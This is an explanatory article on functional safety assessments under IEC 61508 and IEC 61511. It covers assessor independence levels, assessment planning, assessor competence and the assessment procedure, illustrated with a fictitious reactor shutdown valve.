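# Functional safety assessment, independent assessors and certification bodies

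## What a functional safety assessment is asked to judge

A functional safety assessment (FSA) is an independent, evidence-based judgement of whether a safety function will work when needed. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state when a defined danger arises, for example by closing a valve when pressure is too high. Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards require these assessments. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 covers refineries, chemical works and other process plants.

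Functional safety is one part of plant safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter for engineering students in Norway, limits the term to active systems, which detect a hazardous situation and respond to it through electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Thick vessel walls, fire walls and spill dikes also protect people, but the definition excludes them because they detect nothing. It also excludes evacuation plans.

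The standards grew out of a worry about software. Before the 1980s, plants built their shutdown logic from electromechanical relays, which engineers trusted because they could follow what the wiring did. Programmable controllers were more flexible, but a software fault could stay hidden for years until an unusual operating condition triggered it. According to *An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2002), an application note from the equipment maker MTL, engineers knew they could hardly ever prove software correct, and that the specification behind it was just as hard to get right. IEC set up separate studies on hardware and software, merged them in the early 1990s, and issued the seven parts of IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000.

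### One shutdown function and its parts

For example, a chemical reactor may need a safety function that closes a valve in its feed line if the pressure inside climbs too high, so that the reaction runs out of material. Here, the function must act at 12 bar, the valve must close within five seconds, and the vessel may rupture at 15 bar. These numbers, and all later ones for this reactor, are fictitious.

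The function has three parts. The sensor, a pressure transmitter, measures the pressure. The logic unit, a safety controller, compares the reading with the 12 bar limit. The final device, the valve with its actuator, carries out the physical action. A plant's safety instrumented system consists of the sensors, logic units and final devices that carry out the plant's safety functions.

All three parts have to work, and each can fail without anyone noticing. A blocked pipe to the transmitter can hold the reading at a harmless 8 bar while the real pressure rises. A valve that has stood open for two years may have stuck there, and operators expect it to be open in normal running. Plants therefore carry out periodic proof tests to reveal hidden failures.

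Engineers express reliability as the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function fails when it is needed. IEC 61508 divides this scale into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which Lundteigen lists as follows.

| SIL | PFD, low demand | Fails at most about once in | Dangerous failures per hour, high or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
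| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

Low demand means the function has to act less than once a year on average. Some functions act more often, and others run all the time as part of normal operation, as in much machinery and railway signalling. A chance of failure per demand means little for a function that runs continuously, so the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. On this measure, the SIL 1 band is one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 114 years of running.

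The target for the reactor follows from the risk. Suppose that the pressure reaches 12 bar once in ten years, and that the company will tolerate a rupture no more than once in 2,000 years. The frequency of ruptures is the frequency of demands multiplied by the PFD:

0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years.

The function may therefore fail no more than once in 200 demands, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. A separate calculation, which is part of the design, shows whether the chosen transmitter, controller and valve meet that limit.

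IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the general part of IEC 61508, treats a PFD of 0.00001 as the lowest that relatively complex systems can currently achieve, which is why the scale stops at SIL 4. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out even SIL 4 as unrealistic, while many railway signalling functions depend on it.

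### Why a calculation is not enough

A PFD calculation deals with random hardware failures, which occur when heat, corrosion and wear degrade a component until it fails. Nobody can predict when a single component will fail, but thousands of similar components fail at a fairly steady rate, and engineers can combine such rates into a figure for the whole function.

Systematic failures instead come from mistakes in specification, design, software or procedure. Suppose a programmer types 21 bar where the limit should be 12. Every component works, but the function fails on every demand. A second transmitter does not help, because the controller compares both readings with the same wrong limit.

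Assessors can't look up a failure rate for a mistake of this kind. They don't know whether this particular design contains the mistake at all, and records from other projects are only weak evidence. Once someone finds the mistake, the engineers correct it, and any figure for it no longer applies.

Testing the finished function is not enough. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no worse than 0.005, the plant would need about 600 demands in a row without a failure, because a function with a PFD of 0.005 has about a 5% chance of passing that many (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). At one real demand every ten years, that would take 6,000 years. Technicians can simulate demands far faster, but only under conditions they have thought of, and specification mistakes often involve conditions that nobody considered.

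The standards deal with this by a convention. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a company to treat the target PFD as achieved if the work has met all the requirements of the standard. A claim of 0.005 for the reactor therefore rests partly on a calculation about hardware and partly on an inference that people who followed the standard left few serious mistakes in the system.

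IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 therefore contain a lot of text on who is competent to do what, what they must write down, who checks it and how they control changes. These demands rise with the SIL, so a SIL specifies a level of effort as well as a band of probability. In the design tables that Lundteigen reproduces, project management with organisational rules for development and testing is mandatory at all four levels, but its required effectiveness is low for SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium for SIL 3 and high for SIL 4.

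IEC bases its rules against systematic faults on industrial experience and judgement. Nobody can quantify such faults, so nobody can show that the SIL 3 rules leave ten times fewer of them than the SIL 2 rules. Someone therefore has to look at the actual work and decide whether it deserves the confidence that the standard allows. Judging whether a hazard study was any good, rather than just confirming that it exists, takes someone who understands reactors and safety systems.

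Specifications need particular scrutiny. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry body, cites work by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), that traced almost half of serious hazardous incidents to specification errors. Equipment built to a faulty specification can work exactly as specified and still fail to protect people.

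### Five kinds of check on the feed valve

Engineers use verification, validation, audit, assessment and certification to mean different jobs, but people outside the field, and quite a few inside it, confuse them. The IEC definitions don't help much at first, because those of verification and validation begin with the same ten words.

Verification confirms that one phase of the work has produced what its inputs called for. For example, one engineer checks that the controller's program has the same 12 bar pressure limit as its design document, and another checks the valve's data sheet against the closing time in the design. Such checks happen throughout a project, and each is narrow. If the design document contains the wrong limit, even a correct verification of the program will not reveal the error.

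Validation tests the whole installed function against the safety requirements specification, which states what each safety function must do, how fast and how reliably. Technicians apply 12 bar to the transmitter with a test pump and time the valve. It closes in four seconds and the specification allows five, so the function passes. The 61508 Association distinguishes validation, which has to show that the equipment runs as the specification requires, from commissioning, which aims to make it run.

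A functional safety audit checks whether procedures exist, whether they suit their purpose, and whether people follow them. At the reactor, an auditor might pull the records of the last ten changes to trip settings and find two without an approving signature. This matters because an uncontrolled change could turn a setting of 12 into 21. But the auditor does not judge whether the reactor is safe.

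The assessor has to draw that conclusion. IEC 61511 defines an FSA as an "investigation, based on evidence, to judge the functional safety achieved", and the evidence includes the results of all the earlier checks. In the example, the assessor reads the validation report and traces the five-second limit to a hazard study that used pressure data from an older catalyst. With the present catalyst, the pressure climbs from 12 to 15 bar in three seconds, so the valve, which passed its test by closing in four seconds, closes one second too late.

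Testing the valve against the specification could not have found this, because the specification itself was wrong. The Association likewise says that, in general, an assessor considers whether the requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient, as well as whether the system meets them. The assessor then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The FSA and the audit are both mandatory, and IEC 61508 requires the assessor to look at the evidence that audits have taken place.

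In certification, an organisation attests that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard. The maker of the pressure transmitter may hold a certificate that the device conforms to IEC 61508 and suits functions up to SIL 2. The certifier examined the transmitter and how its maker developed it, but knew nothing of this reactor, its catalyst or its 12 bar limit. A function made up of three certified devices can still act too late. A SIL applies to the complete function, from sensor to valve, and IEC notes in its draft that the standard gives no final SIL statement for part of a function.

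IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. Lundteigen names two with international recognition, exida and TÜV. TÜV is a group of separate companies that includes TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Süd and TÜV Nord.

### How the standards relate

IEC 61508 is the generic standard on which committees in particular industries have built their own. Its main direct users are now manufacturers, who use it to develop products such as controllers and transmitters for sale in several industries. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* also lists direct use in niche applications, such as nuclear facilities that generate no power. Plant owners and engineering companies work to IEC 61511, which largely assumes that the devices they buy have certificates or a documented record of earlier use. At the reactor, the transmitter's maker follows IEC 61508. The contractor who joins the transmitter, controller and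 valve into one function and the owner who operates it both follow IEC 61511.

The current edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, was still the published one in mid-November 2026. Voting on the third edition was due to close on 13 November, according to the timetable in IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Among other changes, the new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI software and adds requirements on the independence of those who verify, validate, audit and assess.

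Machinery is an exception to the rule that someone must carry out an FSA. Machine builders can choose between IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, and according to the Association's 2019 guidance, neither explicitly requires an FSA. Managers of dangerous machinery still have to show due diligence, so the Association thinks they need some equivalent form of monitoring and review.

Both standards have moved somewhat closer to IEC 61508 since 2019. The 2021 edition of IEC 62061 introduced a functional safety plan and independence requirements for software verification and for validation. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), which consolidates the 2024 and 2026 amendments, still lists no clause on functional safety assessment in its contents. Its scope begins at the allocation of safety requirements, after the risk assessment in which the mistake with the reactor arose.

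TÜV Rheinland's *Understanding the new ISO 13849-1 for machinery testing* reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now calls for a functional safety plan, and that someone other than the designer should carry out the validation. In *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you*, Nix (2023) lists the management of functional safety among the changes, but not assessment. The 2019 observation therefore appears to hold. A machine builder can still buy an assessment voluntarily from TÜV Rheinland, which offers FSAs as a route to certifying products to ISO 13849-1.

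### Who takes part

Under IEC 61511 the plant owner must ensure that FSAs take place, and in most developed countries the law punishes owners who neglect their duty of care. The engineering contractor, system integrator and equipment manufacturer must also comply with the FSA clauses, and each holds part of the evidence. For the reactor, the manufacturer has the failure data for the valve, the integrator has the program and its test records, and the owner has the hazard study and knows about the new catalyst.

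The assessor brings this evidence together and judges it. Assessors often come from an outside company that had no part in the design, though a colleague who is sufficiently independent of the project may sometimes do the assessment. A certification body may already have certified some of the devices, and the same firm may also sell assessments. A national accreditation body formally recognises certification and inspection bodies as competent and impartial.

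A regulator, such as the HSE in Britain, usually reviews an FSA that it did not commission. The Association expects the regulator to want evidence that the owner manages the risk, and a completed assessment is part of that evidence.

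## How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508 has three levels of independence for an assessor: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. The required level rises with the harm a failure could cause and with the SIL of the safety function. IEC 61511 is looser for process plants and requires one senior person from outside the project, whatever the SIL.

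People are poor judges of their own work. The engineer who set the reactor's limit at 12 bar has already judged it right once and will probably do so again. James Lynskey, a consultant at the testing and certification company Intertek, calls this self-confirmation bias in the company's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). He explains that the required level of independence rises because a higher risk calls for stronger protection against this bias.

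### Person, department and organisation

The three definitions go back to the first edition of the standard. In the IEC (1997) draft, an independent person is separate from the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for that work, and an independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations "by management and other resources".

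Suppose a contractor's control department designs a reactor's safety function. A colleague in that department who has spent the year working on another plant can be an independent person. An engineer from the contractor's safety department belongs to an independent department, and a consultancy that took no part in the design is an independent organisation.

An assessor who is more distant from the project also faces less pressure. The colleague may report to the manager who promised the client a start-up date. The safety engineer has a different manager, but both managers may report to the same director. The consultancy does not report to that director, but it is still paid for its work, and none of the definitions covers payment.

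All three definitions require independence only from the phase of work under assessment. An engineer who wrote the safety requirements specification but took no part in the installation could therefore assess the installation as an independent person, even though the installers worked from that specification and any error in it is the engineer's own. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), a British guidance document, is stricter. It requires the assessor's judgement to be independent of everyone who designs, develops or operates the system.

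### One table for harm and one for SIL

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning. For most of them, including the hazard study, installation and operation, how independent the assessor must be depends on how many people could be hurt if the safety function failed when needed. IEC's 1997 draft of the general part gives these typical categories.

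| Consequence | Typical meaning | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minor injury, such as a temporary loss of function | Person |
| B | Serious permanent injury to one or more people, or one death | Person or department |
| C | Several deaths | Department or organisation |
| D | Very many deaths | Organisation |

Each company has to define the categories before it uses the table, taking account of good practice in its industry. IEC gives no numbers for "several" or "very many". Whether eight deaths fall under C or D is therefore open to argument, and the category determines whether an in-house department could ever do the assessment.

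The realisation phase, in which engineers design and build the hardware and software, has its own table based on the SIL. The next table shows the marks from the first edition, followed by those from the 2010 edition.

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR / X | HR1 / X1 | NR / Y | NR / Y |
| Independent department | – | HR2 / X2 | HR1 / X1 | NR / Y |
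| Independent organisation | – | – | HR2 / X2 | HR / X |

SIL 1 needs an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. The consequence table follows the same pattern from A to D. Neither table covers the two phases that deal with other kinds of protection, such as mechanical devices.

The standard uses two scales, possible harm and SIL, because the hazard study begins before anyone has assigned a SIL, when only the possible harm can be used. The scales also measure different things, since the SIL depends on how often the danger arises and on what other protection the plant has. A function that guards against five deaths may need only SIL 1 if a relief valve and a blast wall already provide most of the protection.

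The two tables can therefore require different levels of independence for the same function. Suppose a rupture of the reactor could kill three operators. That is consequence C, so the assessor of the hazard study must come from at least a separate department. The function is SIL 2, so an independent person may be enough to assess its design. The catalyst mistake in the earlier example was in the hazard study, where the stricter requirement applies.

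### What the marks mean

HR ("highly recommended") marks the lowest level of independence that IEC recommends for that column. NR ("not recommended") means that the level is insufficient. A dash means that IEC makes no recommendation for or against that level, so a company may hire an outside organisation for a SIL 1 function.

IEC 61508 uses the same abbreviations in the tables of design techniques that Lundteigen reproduces. A company has to explain why it left out an HR technique and justify using an NR one. Under the first edition, a company that uses less independence than the independence table recommends should likewise explain its reasons in detail. If it lets one colleague assess a SIL 3 function, for example, it should document why that was good enough.

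The draft is a little unclear about how binding these levels are. Its text says that the minimum level "shall be" as the tables specify, which is IEC's wording for a requirement, but the entries in the tables are recommendations. The 2010 edition kept the same levels but replaced the recommendations with the marks X and Y. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from a maker of control systems, defines X as "minimum required" and Y as "insufficient".

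The heading of the 2010 table also lists "systematic capability" next to the SIL. Systematic capability rates, from 1 to 4, how well a device's development guards against systematic failures. A pressure transmitter isn't a complete function with its own SIL, so its maker can use the systematic capability it wants to claim to look up how independent its assessor must be.

### The choice at SIL 2 and SIL 3

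For SIL 2 and SIL 3, and for consequences B and C, the table lists two levels of independence, but only one applies to a given project. If the company chooses HR1, the higher level is not required, and if it chooses HR2, the lower level becomes "not recommended".

IEC lists five factors that tend to favour the higher level:

- little previous experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- a more novel design
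- more novel technology
- less standardisation of the design features.

These factors affect how likely it is that a serious mistake is still hidden. If a design has run in fifty plants for ten years, many people have had the chance to find its faults. With a new design, the assessor may be the first person outside the project to look at it closely.

IEC sets no weights for the factors and no threshold for choosing the higher level. One company may choose it because of a single novel feature, while another may require three. Unless an industry standard settles the choice, the company should record why it chose the level it did. The assessment plan must also state the level, and both the assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety must approve the plan. The assessors therefore have a say in how independent they must be.

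Summaries of the table tend to leave out the condition. According to Yokogawa, an independent person can assess a SIL 2 function, "but preferably" an independent department should do it. IEC's draft has no such general preference. Under the draft, an independent person is enough for a familiar design but not for a sufficiently novel one. Yokogawa sells assessments, so a general preference for more independence suits its business, though it does mention in its key to the table that the choice depends on the organisation and other factors.

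### Three cases

Suppose the reactor's feed valve is at SIL 2 and the contractor has already built fifteen functions like it. Each uses the same models of transmitter, controller and valve, and the program consists of standard blocks from the controller's library. None of the five factors points to the higher level, so a colleague from the control department who took no part in the design can assess it. The contractor notes the fifteen earlier projects as its reason. The hazard study must still be assessed by someone from another department, because three people could die. The company can appoint two assessors, or one who meets the stricter requirement for both.

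Now suppose the owner switches to a catalyst so fast that closing the valve at 12 bar would be too late. The contractor writes a program that predicts the pressure from the temperature and the feed rate and closes the valve in advance. The target is still SIL 2, but the contractor has never built such a function, the program is far more complex than a comparison with a fixed limit, and no standard block exists for it. The higher level of independence therefore applies, and a colleague from the same department can no longer be the assessor. If all the contractor's engineers work in one department, it has to hire somebody from outside.

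In the third case, a safety controller carries out nine SIL 1 functions and one SIL 3 function. The function with the highest SIL determines how independent the assessor must be for the whole system. The assessor must therefore come from a separate department, or from a separate organisation if the design is novel, even though the SIL 1 functions alone would need only an independent person.

This may seem stricter than necessary, but the ten functions share a controller and a power supply, and perhaps parts of the program. A mistake in one of the SIL 1 functions could stop the controller and so disable the SIL 3 function. The rule applies to each safety system, so the contractor could move the SIL 3 function to its own controller. An independent person could then assess the other nine, once somebody had confirmed that the two systems were separate.

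Companies often get the step from SIL 2 to SIL 3 wrong, according to Intertek. A company that has always relied on an independent colleague keeps that arrangement for its first SIL 3 project. It discovers the problem late, when the assessors are already working inside the project team and outside help is hard to fit in. The evidence for this is discussion on a recent training course, and Intertek sells the outside help. Still, readers can check the main point against the table, where an independent person is insufficient at SIL 3.

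### When a colleague counts as an outside organisation

An independent organisation does not have to be another company. *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a page from the automation equipment maker Omron, reproduces IEC's answer to whether the higher levels call for third-party certification. It depends on how the company is organised and what expertise it has.

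A large company's internal body may count as an independent organisation if it is skilled in risk assessment and safety systems and its management and resources are separate from those of the development team. For example, an oil company's central safety division could assess a SIL 4 function at one of the company's refineries. The division would need its own budget and managers, with the refinery's management having no power over either.

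A small company may need an outside assessor even for SIL 1. If an integrator has four engineers and all four worked on the reactor's safety function, none of them can act as the independent person.

The same reasoning should apply to legally separate companies. A subsidiary is not independent if it takes its orders and its money from the director who runs the project. The independent organisation can be a certification body, a consultancy or a suitable in-house division, and none of this requires a certificate.

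An in-house body's independence is harder for outsiders to judge. A client can easily see that a consultancy is a different company, but has to study reporting lines and budgets to find out whether a safety division is really separate.

### The looser rule for process plants

The tables in IEC 61508 apply unless an industry's own standard sets a different rule. IEC 61511, which covers process plants, instead requires a team with the technical, application and operations expertise the plant needs, including at least one "senior competent person" who is not involved in the work.

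IEC 61511 suggests five stages for assessments, and who counts as independent depends on the stage. For stages 1 to 3, which run from the hazard study to the last check before start-up, the senior person must not belong to the project's design team. For stages 4 and 5, which follow a period of operation or a modification, the senior person must not be involved in operating and maintaining the safety system.

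The SIL does not affect this minimum. Those who plan the assessment must consider the level of independence, but IEC 61511 does not specify which level to choose. A note adds that a large team may want more than one independent senior member. Another note lists SIL, complexity and experience with similar designs as factors in the number and size of assessments. In IEC 61508, by contrast, complexity and experience help to decide how independent the assessor must be.

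At SIL 3, IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 differ greatly in how independent the assessor must be. A plant owner could meet the minimum in IEC 61511 with a team of five, four of whom designed the safety function, if the fifth is a senior engineer who reports to the same manager. Under IEC 61508, the assessors of the same design would have to come from a separate department or organisation. The maker of the controller and the owner of the plant may therefore follow different rules for the same SIL 3 function.

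The independence rules in IEC 61511 are odd in two other ways. An independent person, who does no work on the system, must carry out the functional safety audit, which only checks procedures. Designers therefore can't perform the audit, but they can make up most of the team that judges whether the plant is safe. After a modification, that team's senior person must be independent only of operation and maintenance. Taken literally, this rule could allow the engineer who designed the modification to fill that role.

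There are still good arguments for the looser rule. One is that assessors need knowledge that outsiders often lack. The 61508 Association observes that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed, and that it takes broad and deep understanding to see what is missing. A consultant would have to think to ask whether the catalyst had changed, but an operations engineer at the reactor would already know. An outsider can miss a lot in the time available, which Lundteigen says is typically a few days of preparation for one or two people, followed by one or two days of visits and interviews, with spot checks on the main documents.

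The Association wants assessments to be constructive and collaborative, and advises assessors to be more understanding if the project team becomes defensive. People may speak more openly in front of colleagues than in front of a stranger.

Process plants also buy much of their safety equipment already certified, so the most complicated software has usually been independently assessed. Combining known devices is simpler than developing them.

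The last argument is limited because certificates don't cover mistakes about the particular plant, such as a valve that is too slow for the catalyst. These mistakes often come from assumptions that the whole design team shares, and four designers on an assessment team of five bring those assumptions to the assessment.

The position of the single independent member is also weak. IEC 61511 has no rule for what happens if this member disagrees with the others. The member must be senior, which helps because a senior engineer is harder to ignore, but seniority gives little protection if the team's manager also decides that engineer's next promotion.

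Neither standard gives accident figures to show that its rule works better, so the choice rests on judgement. The difference is small for SIL 1 and familiar SIL 2 functions, because IEC 61508 also accepts one independent person there. The case against IEC 61511's looser rule is stronger at SIL 3 and above, though owners may do more than it requires. For a SIL 3 function, it would be sensible to have a leader from another department or company make the final decision, with plant engineers on the team to supply local knowledge. Yokogawa already combines the two standards, using the five stages of IEC 61511 with the independence table of IEC 61508.

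### Cars and railways

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the most demanding). The 2018 edition does not require a functional safety assessment at ASIL A. At ASIL B it recommends one, by someone who did not produce the work. At ASIL C the assessor must come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

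A carmaker can meet even the ASIL D independence requirement with its own staff. The mention of release authority is useful because it separates the decision to ship the car from the judgement that the car is safe. ISO 26262 also requires a reviewer with the highest degree of independence for the hazard analysis at every ASIL. An error in that analysis could lead to the wrong ASIL for all later work, and therefore to an assessor who is not independent enough.

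The railway standard EN 50129 is closer to IEC 61508, and CENELEC (2001), the European committee for electrotechnical standards, described its draft as based on that standard's principles. In EN 50129, the SIL mainly affects how strictly a supplier must separate its designers, verifiers and validators. The assessor must be independent of the project at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

### What the third edition changes

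The tables in the first edition of IEC 61508 cover only the functional safety assessment. For verification, IEC's 1997 draft says that the degree of independence depends on factors such as the project's size, complexity and novelty, and leaves the specifics to industry standards. At the reactor, the person who checks that the program contains the right pressure limit could be the programmer's closest colleague.

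The third edition adds an Annex B, which in IEC's 2025 draft sets minimum levels of independence in three tables, one for verification, one for validation, and one for audit and assessment together. The annex is normative, so a company must follow it to claim conformity with the standard. The draft also gives the functional safety audit its own clause, separate from the one on assessment.

Nobody can repeat every test and review within a few days, so the assessor has to rely on the records of earlier checks. If the same people designed, checked and tested the function, even an independent assessor has little independent evidence. Setting minimum levels of independence for the earlier checks should improve that evidence, but it would require more staff or outside help, which will be hardest for small companies.

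Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, lists the edition as in development, with voting on the final draft closing on 13 November 2026. The change will affect manufacturers first, because plant owners will keep following their own rule, which requires one senior person from outside, until IEC also revises IEC 61511.

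## Planning the assessment, choosing the assessors and giving the verdict

Independence does little good if the assessor has too little time or the project chooses which documents to show. IEC 61511 therefore requires companies to plan each FSA in advance. The 61508 Association explains that, at first, the project's safety management plan need only state who is responsible for the assessment, when it takes place and what it produces. A formal assessment plan follows when the work starts.

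### The eight items in the plan

IEC 61511 lists eight things that the planners must consider. The right-hand column gives an example of each for the reactor's feed valve.

| Item | At the reactor |
|---|---|
| Scope | The whole function from transmitter to valve, and the hazard study behind it |
| Participants | A lead assessor from a consultancy and an operations engineer from the plant |
| Skills, responsibilities and authority | Who knows the reaction chemistry, and who decides the verdict |
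| Information produced | Completed checklists and a report with recommendations |
| Other safety bodies | The certifier of the transmitter, and the regulator |
| Resources | Two assessors for five days, plus a technician with a test pump |
| Independence | At least one senior engineer from outside the design team |
| Reassessment after changes | A new catalyst, feed rate or pressure limit reopens the assessment |

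Scope is difficult because several companies share one safety function. Nunns points out in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that a system integrator may supply only the logic unit, while an engineering contractor typically supplies everything from sensor to valve. If one assessor looks only at the controller and another only at the valve, perhaps nobody compares the valve's four-second closing time with the three seconds that the new catalyst allows. *Functional safety assessment*, a 2012 guide from ABB, where Nunns worked, cites a clause of IEC 61508 that requires assessors to include suppliers' claims of compliance. Someone still has to check that the claims are compatible with each other, and the plant owner is best placed to arrange this.

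The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires the assessor's report to include at least the exact scope of the assessment, the conditions assumed, references to the evidence, the methods used, and a description and classification of any deviations from the standard. In *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, American guidance for mining equipment, Sammarco and Fries (2003) also ask for the version number of every document and a list of safety claims that lack support. The assumed conditions can matter years later. For example, if the report names the catalyst in use at the time, an engineer who plans to change it can see that the verdict may no longer hold.

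The plan names other safety bodies so that none of them wrongly assumes another has checked the software. Asking early what a regulator will want also helps. In guidance on assessing software, the 61508 Association (2023) warns that the HSE's participation does not commit its inspectors to accept such an assessment as sufficient evidence of safety.

Planners can easily confuse the independence rules in IEC 61508 with those in IEC 61511. ABB's guide describes a policy of following IEC 61511, but its list of what a plan must contain includes independence in accordance with IEC 61508.

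Sammarco and Fries want any change to pass its assessment before anyone makes the change. The assessor can reuse earlier results if a further assessment covers the effect of anything new.

### Why both sides approve the plan

Guidance differs on who should write the assessment plan. *Guidance on producing an ISA plan for assessing a safety case*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives the job to the independent safety assessor (ISA). Sammarco and Fries give it to the manufacturer, the integrator or the user, and ideally to all of them together. The 61508 Association accepts a plan written by the assessors, the managers responsible for functional safety, or both, but wants all parties to approve it before the assessment.

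The assessors need a say in the assessment plan because they will sign the verdict. A plan written by the project team alone could leave out the hazard study or allow only half a day for the software. The project team also has to agree to the plan, because it must release engineers for interviews, find records and perhaps keep the reactor idle during a test. A team that has accepted the checklist in advance is also less likely to dispute it later.

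But shared approval lets the people under assessment bargain over the plan. A manager with a start-up date to meet may press for fewer interviews or a narrower scope, and an assessor who wants the next contract may agree. Readers of the final report won't know what the first draft of the plan contained.

ABB gives the side being assessed a role in the assessment. The lead assessor writes the plan, but the manager of the local engineering centre approves it, and the assessment team must include the lead engineer of the project under assessment. To offset this, a central competency centre has to approve every report, and it does the assessment itself if the local centre has no suitable independent person. A safeguard that takes less work would be to keep the assessor's first draft and record who asked for each cut.

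### Access to people, records and equipment

IEC 61508 gives assessors the right of access to everyone involved in work on the safety system, and to all relevant information and equipment, including software. For the reactor, this covers the programmer, the program, earlier versions of the hazard study and the valve.

Assessors need to talk to people because records can omit changes, such as a new catalyst, that nobody thought to write down. They need to see the equipment because what technicians installed may differ from the drawing. In Sammarco and Fries's approach, the assessor chooses tests and watches them, including some with deliberately injected faults. ABB's assessors reserve the right to redo work.

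An assessor can't conclude much from evidence that the project has selected. Suppose the reactor project has 40 documents and four contain a serious mistake. An assessor who picks eight at random has about a 61% chance of opening at least one of those four. If the project picks the eight, the chance can drop to zero, and the finished report may look just as convincing. A good assessor improves on random choice by starting with the documents most likely to contain mistakes, which requires free access.

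A supplier may refuse to show its program code because it is a trade secret. The assessor may be able to rely on a certificate for that part, but should state the gap in the report and limit the conclusion accordingly. The contract should settle such questions beforehand. The IET's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* warns that a contract that does not permit an adequate assessment may itself compromise safety.

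### What an assessor has to know

Assessors have to understand both the safety equipment and the process it protects. Someone with twenty years in railway signalling, for example, may understand the controller very well but know nothing about runaway reactions. Sammarco and Fries, who adapt an annex of IEC 61508, list engineering knowledge of the application and the technology, safety engineering, and the relevant law. They want more rigorous proof of competence, and earlier experience that matches the job more closely, where the consequences are worse, the SIL is higher or the design is newer.

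The 61508 Association considers audit skill essential too, because assessors get much of their evidence by auditing. They have to sample records sensibly, follow a requirement from one document to the next, and ask for proof when someone says a test took place. The Association expects the person with overall accountability to be an expert who can think beyond the standard rules.

It is much harder to test whether someone will notice what is missing. A checklist question about the valve's closing time prompts the assessor to look it up, but may not prompt them to consider the catalyst. An experienced assessor might think of the catalyst by asking what could make the pressure rise faster than the hazard study assumed. The Association adds that people working outside their experience are often unaware of what they don't know, so an assessor's own confidence is poor evidence of competence.

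### Personal certificates

Many companies ask for a personal certificate as proof of competence. TÜV NORD's *Personnel certification IEC 61508* describes a programme with three levels. The first covers the fundamentals, the second the competence to plan, carry out and document assessments, and the third the management of functional safety. TÜV Rheinland runs courses for functional safety engineers that last a few days and end with an exam. The Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) programme, which exida administers, requires several years of relevant experience and an exam. The 61508 Association keeps a register of experienced assessors who use CASS, its scheme for assessing conformity with the standards.

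The exams mainly test knowledge of the standards, such as the vocabulary, the phases of the safety life cycle, and how to choose a SIL or calculate a PFD. The harder exams also include problems to work through. Someone who passes is unlikely to confuse an audit with an assessment, which is of some value because the mistake is common.

However, an exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas people at the reactor may not think to mention the catalyst. An exam also cannot show how someone behaves when a project director is pressing them to sign by a deadline. TÜV NORD's programme covers developing electronic systems, so someone certified under it may be able to assess a controller without having worked on a chemical plant.

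Sammarco and Fries treat registrations and certificates as one of ten considerations. A plant owner could also ask candidates for an old report, with the client's name removed, and have them explain how they found the most serious fault it describes.

### From entry meeting to exit meeting

The standards prescribe no set procedure. The 61508 Association suggests one taken from ordinary auditing:

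1. The assessor prepares the plan and the checklists, and the project names a contact person.
2. At the entry meeting, they go through the process and the checklist.
3. The contact person collects evidence for each item.
4. The assessor reviews the evidence clause by clause and lists whatever needs explaining.
5. The assessor and the team meet to clear up the items on the list.
6. The assessor writes the report, and both sides review the results at the exit meeting.

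The typical assessment Lundteigen describes takes four to ten person-days, assuming "a few days" of preparation means three and excluding the project team's own hours. The assessors spot-check documents such as the safety management plan, hazard studies, safety requirements specification and SIL calculations, as well as the training of the people involved.

With so little time, it makes sense to follow a few items from start to finish, as Sammarco and Fries recommend. At the reactor, the assessor could trace the 12 bar limit from the hazard study to the specification, the program and the test record. If the number changes between these stages, or nobody can say where it came from, the assessor has found a problem.

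Checklists help assessors cover the full scope of an assessment. A 61508 Association template for software (2023) has columns for each item's purpose, the clauses it refers to, the supporting documents and the assessor's comments, which makes it hard to tick off an item without naming a document. But Nunns warns against using checklists rigidly or as the only way to decide whether there is enough evidence.

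Sammarco and Fries divide shortcomings into missing, insufficient and inappropriate evidence. If the project has no record of how fast the valve closes, the evidence is missing. A single test with an empty pipe is insufficient, and a test of another valve model is inappropriate. The project team can then see whether it has to find a record, do more tests or do different ones.

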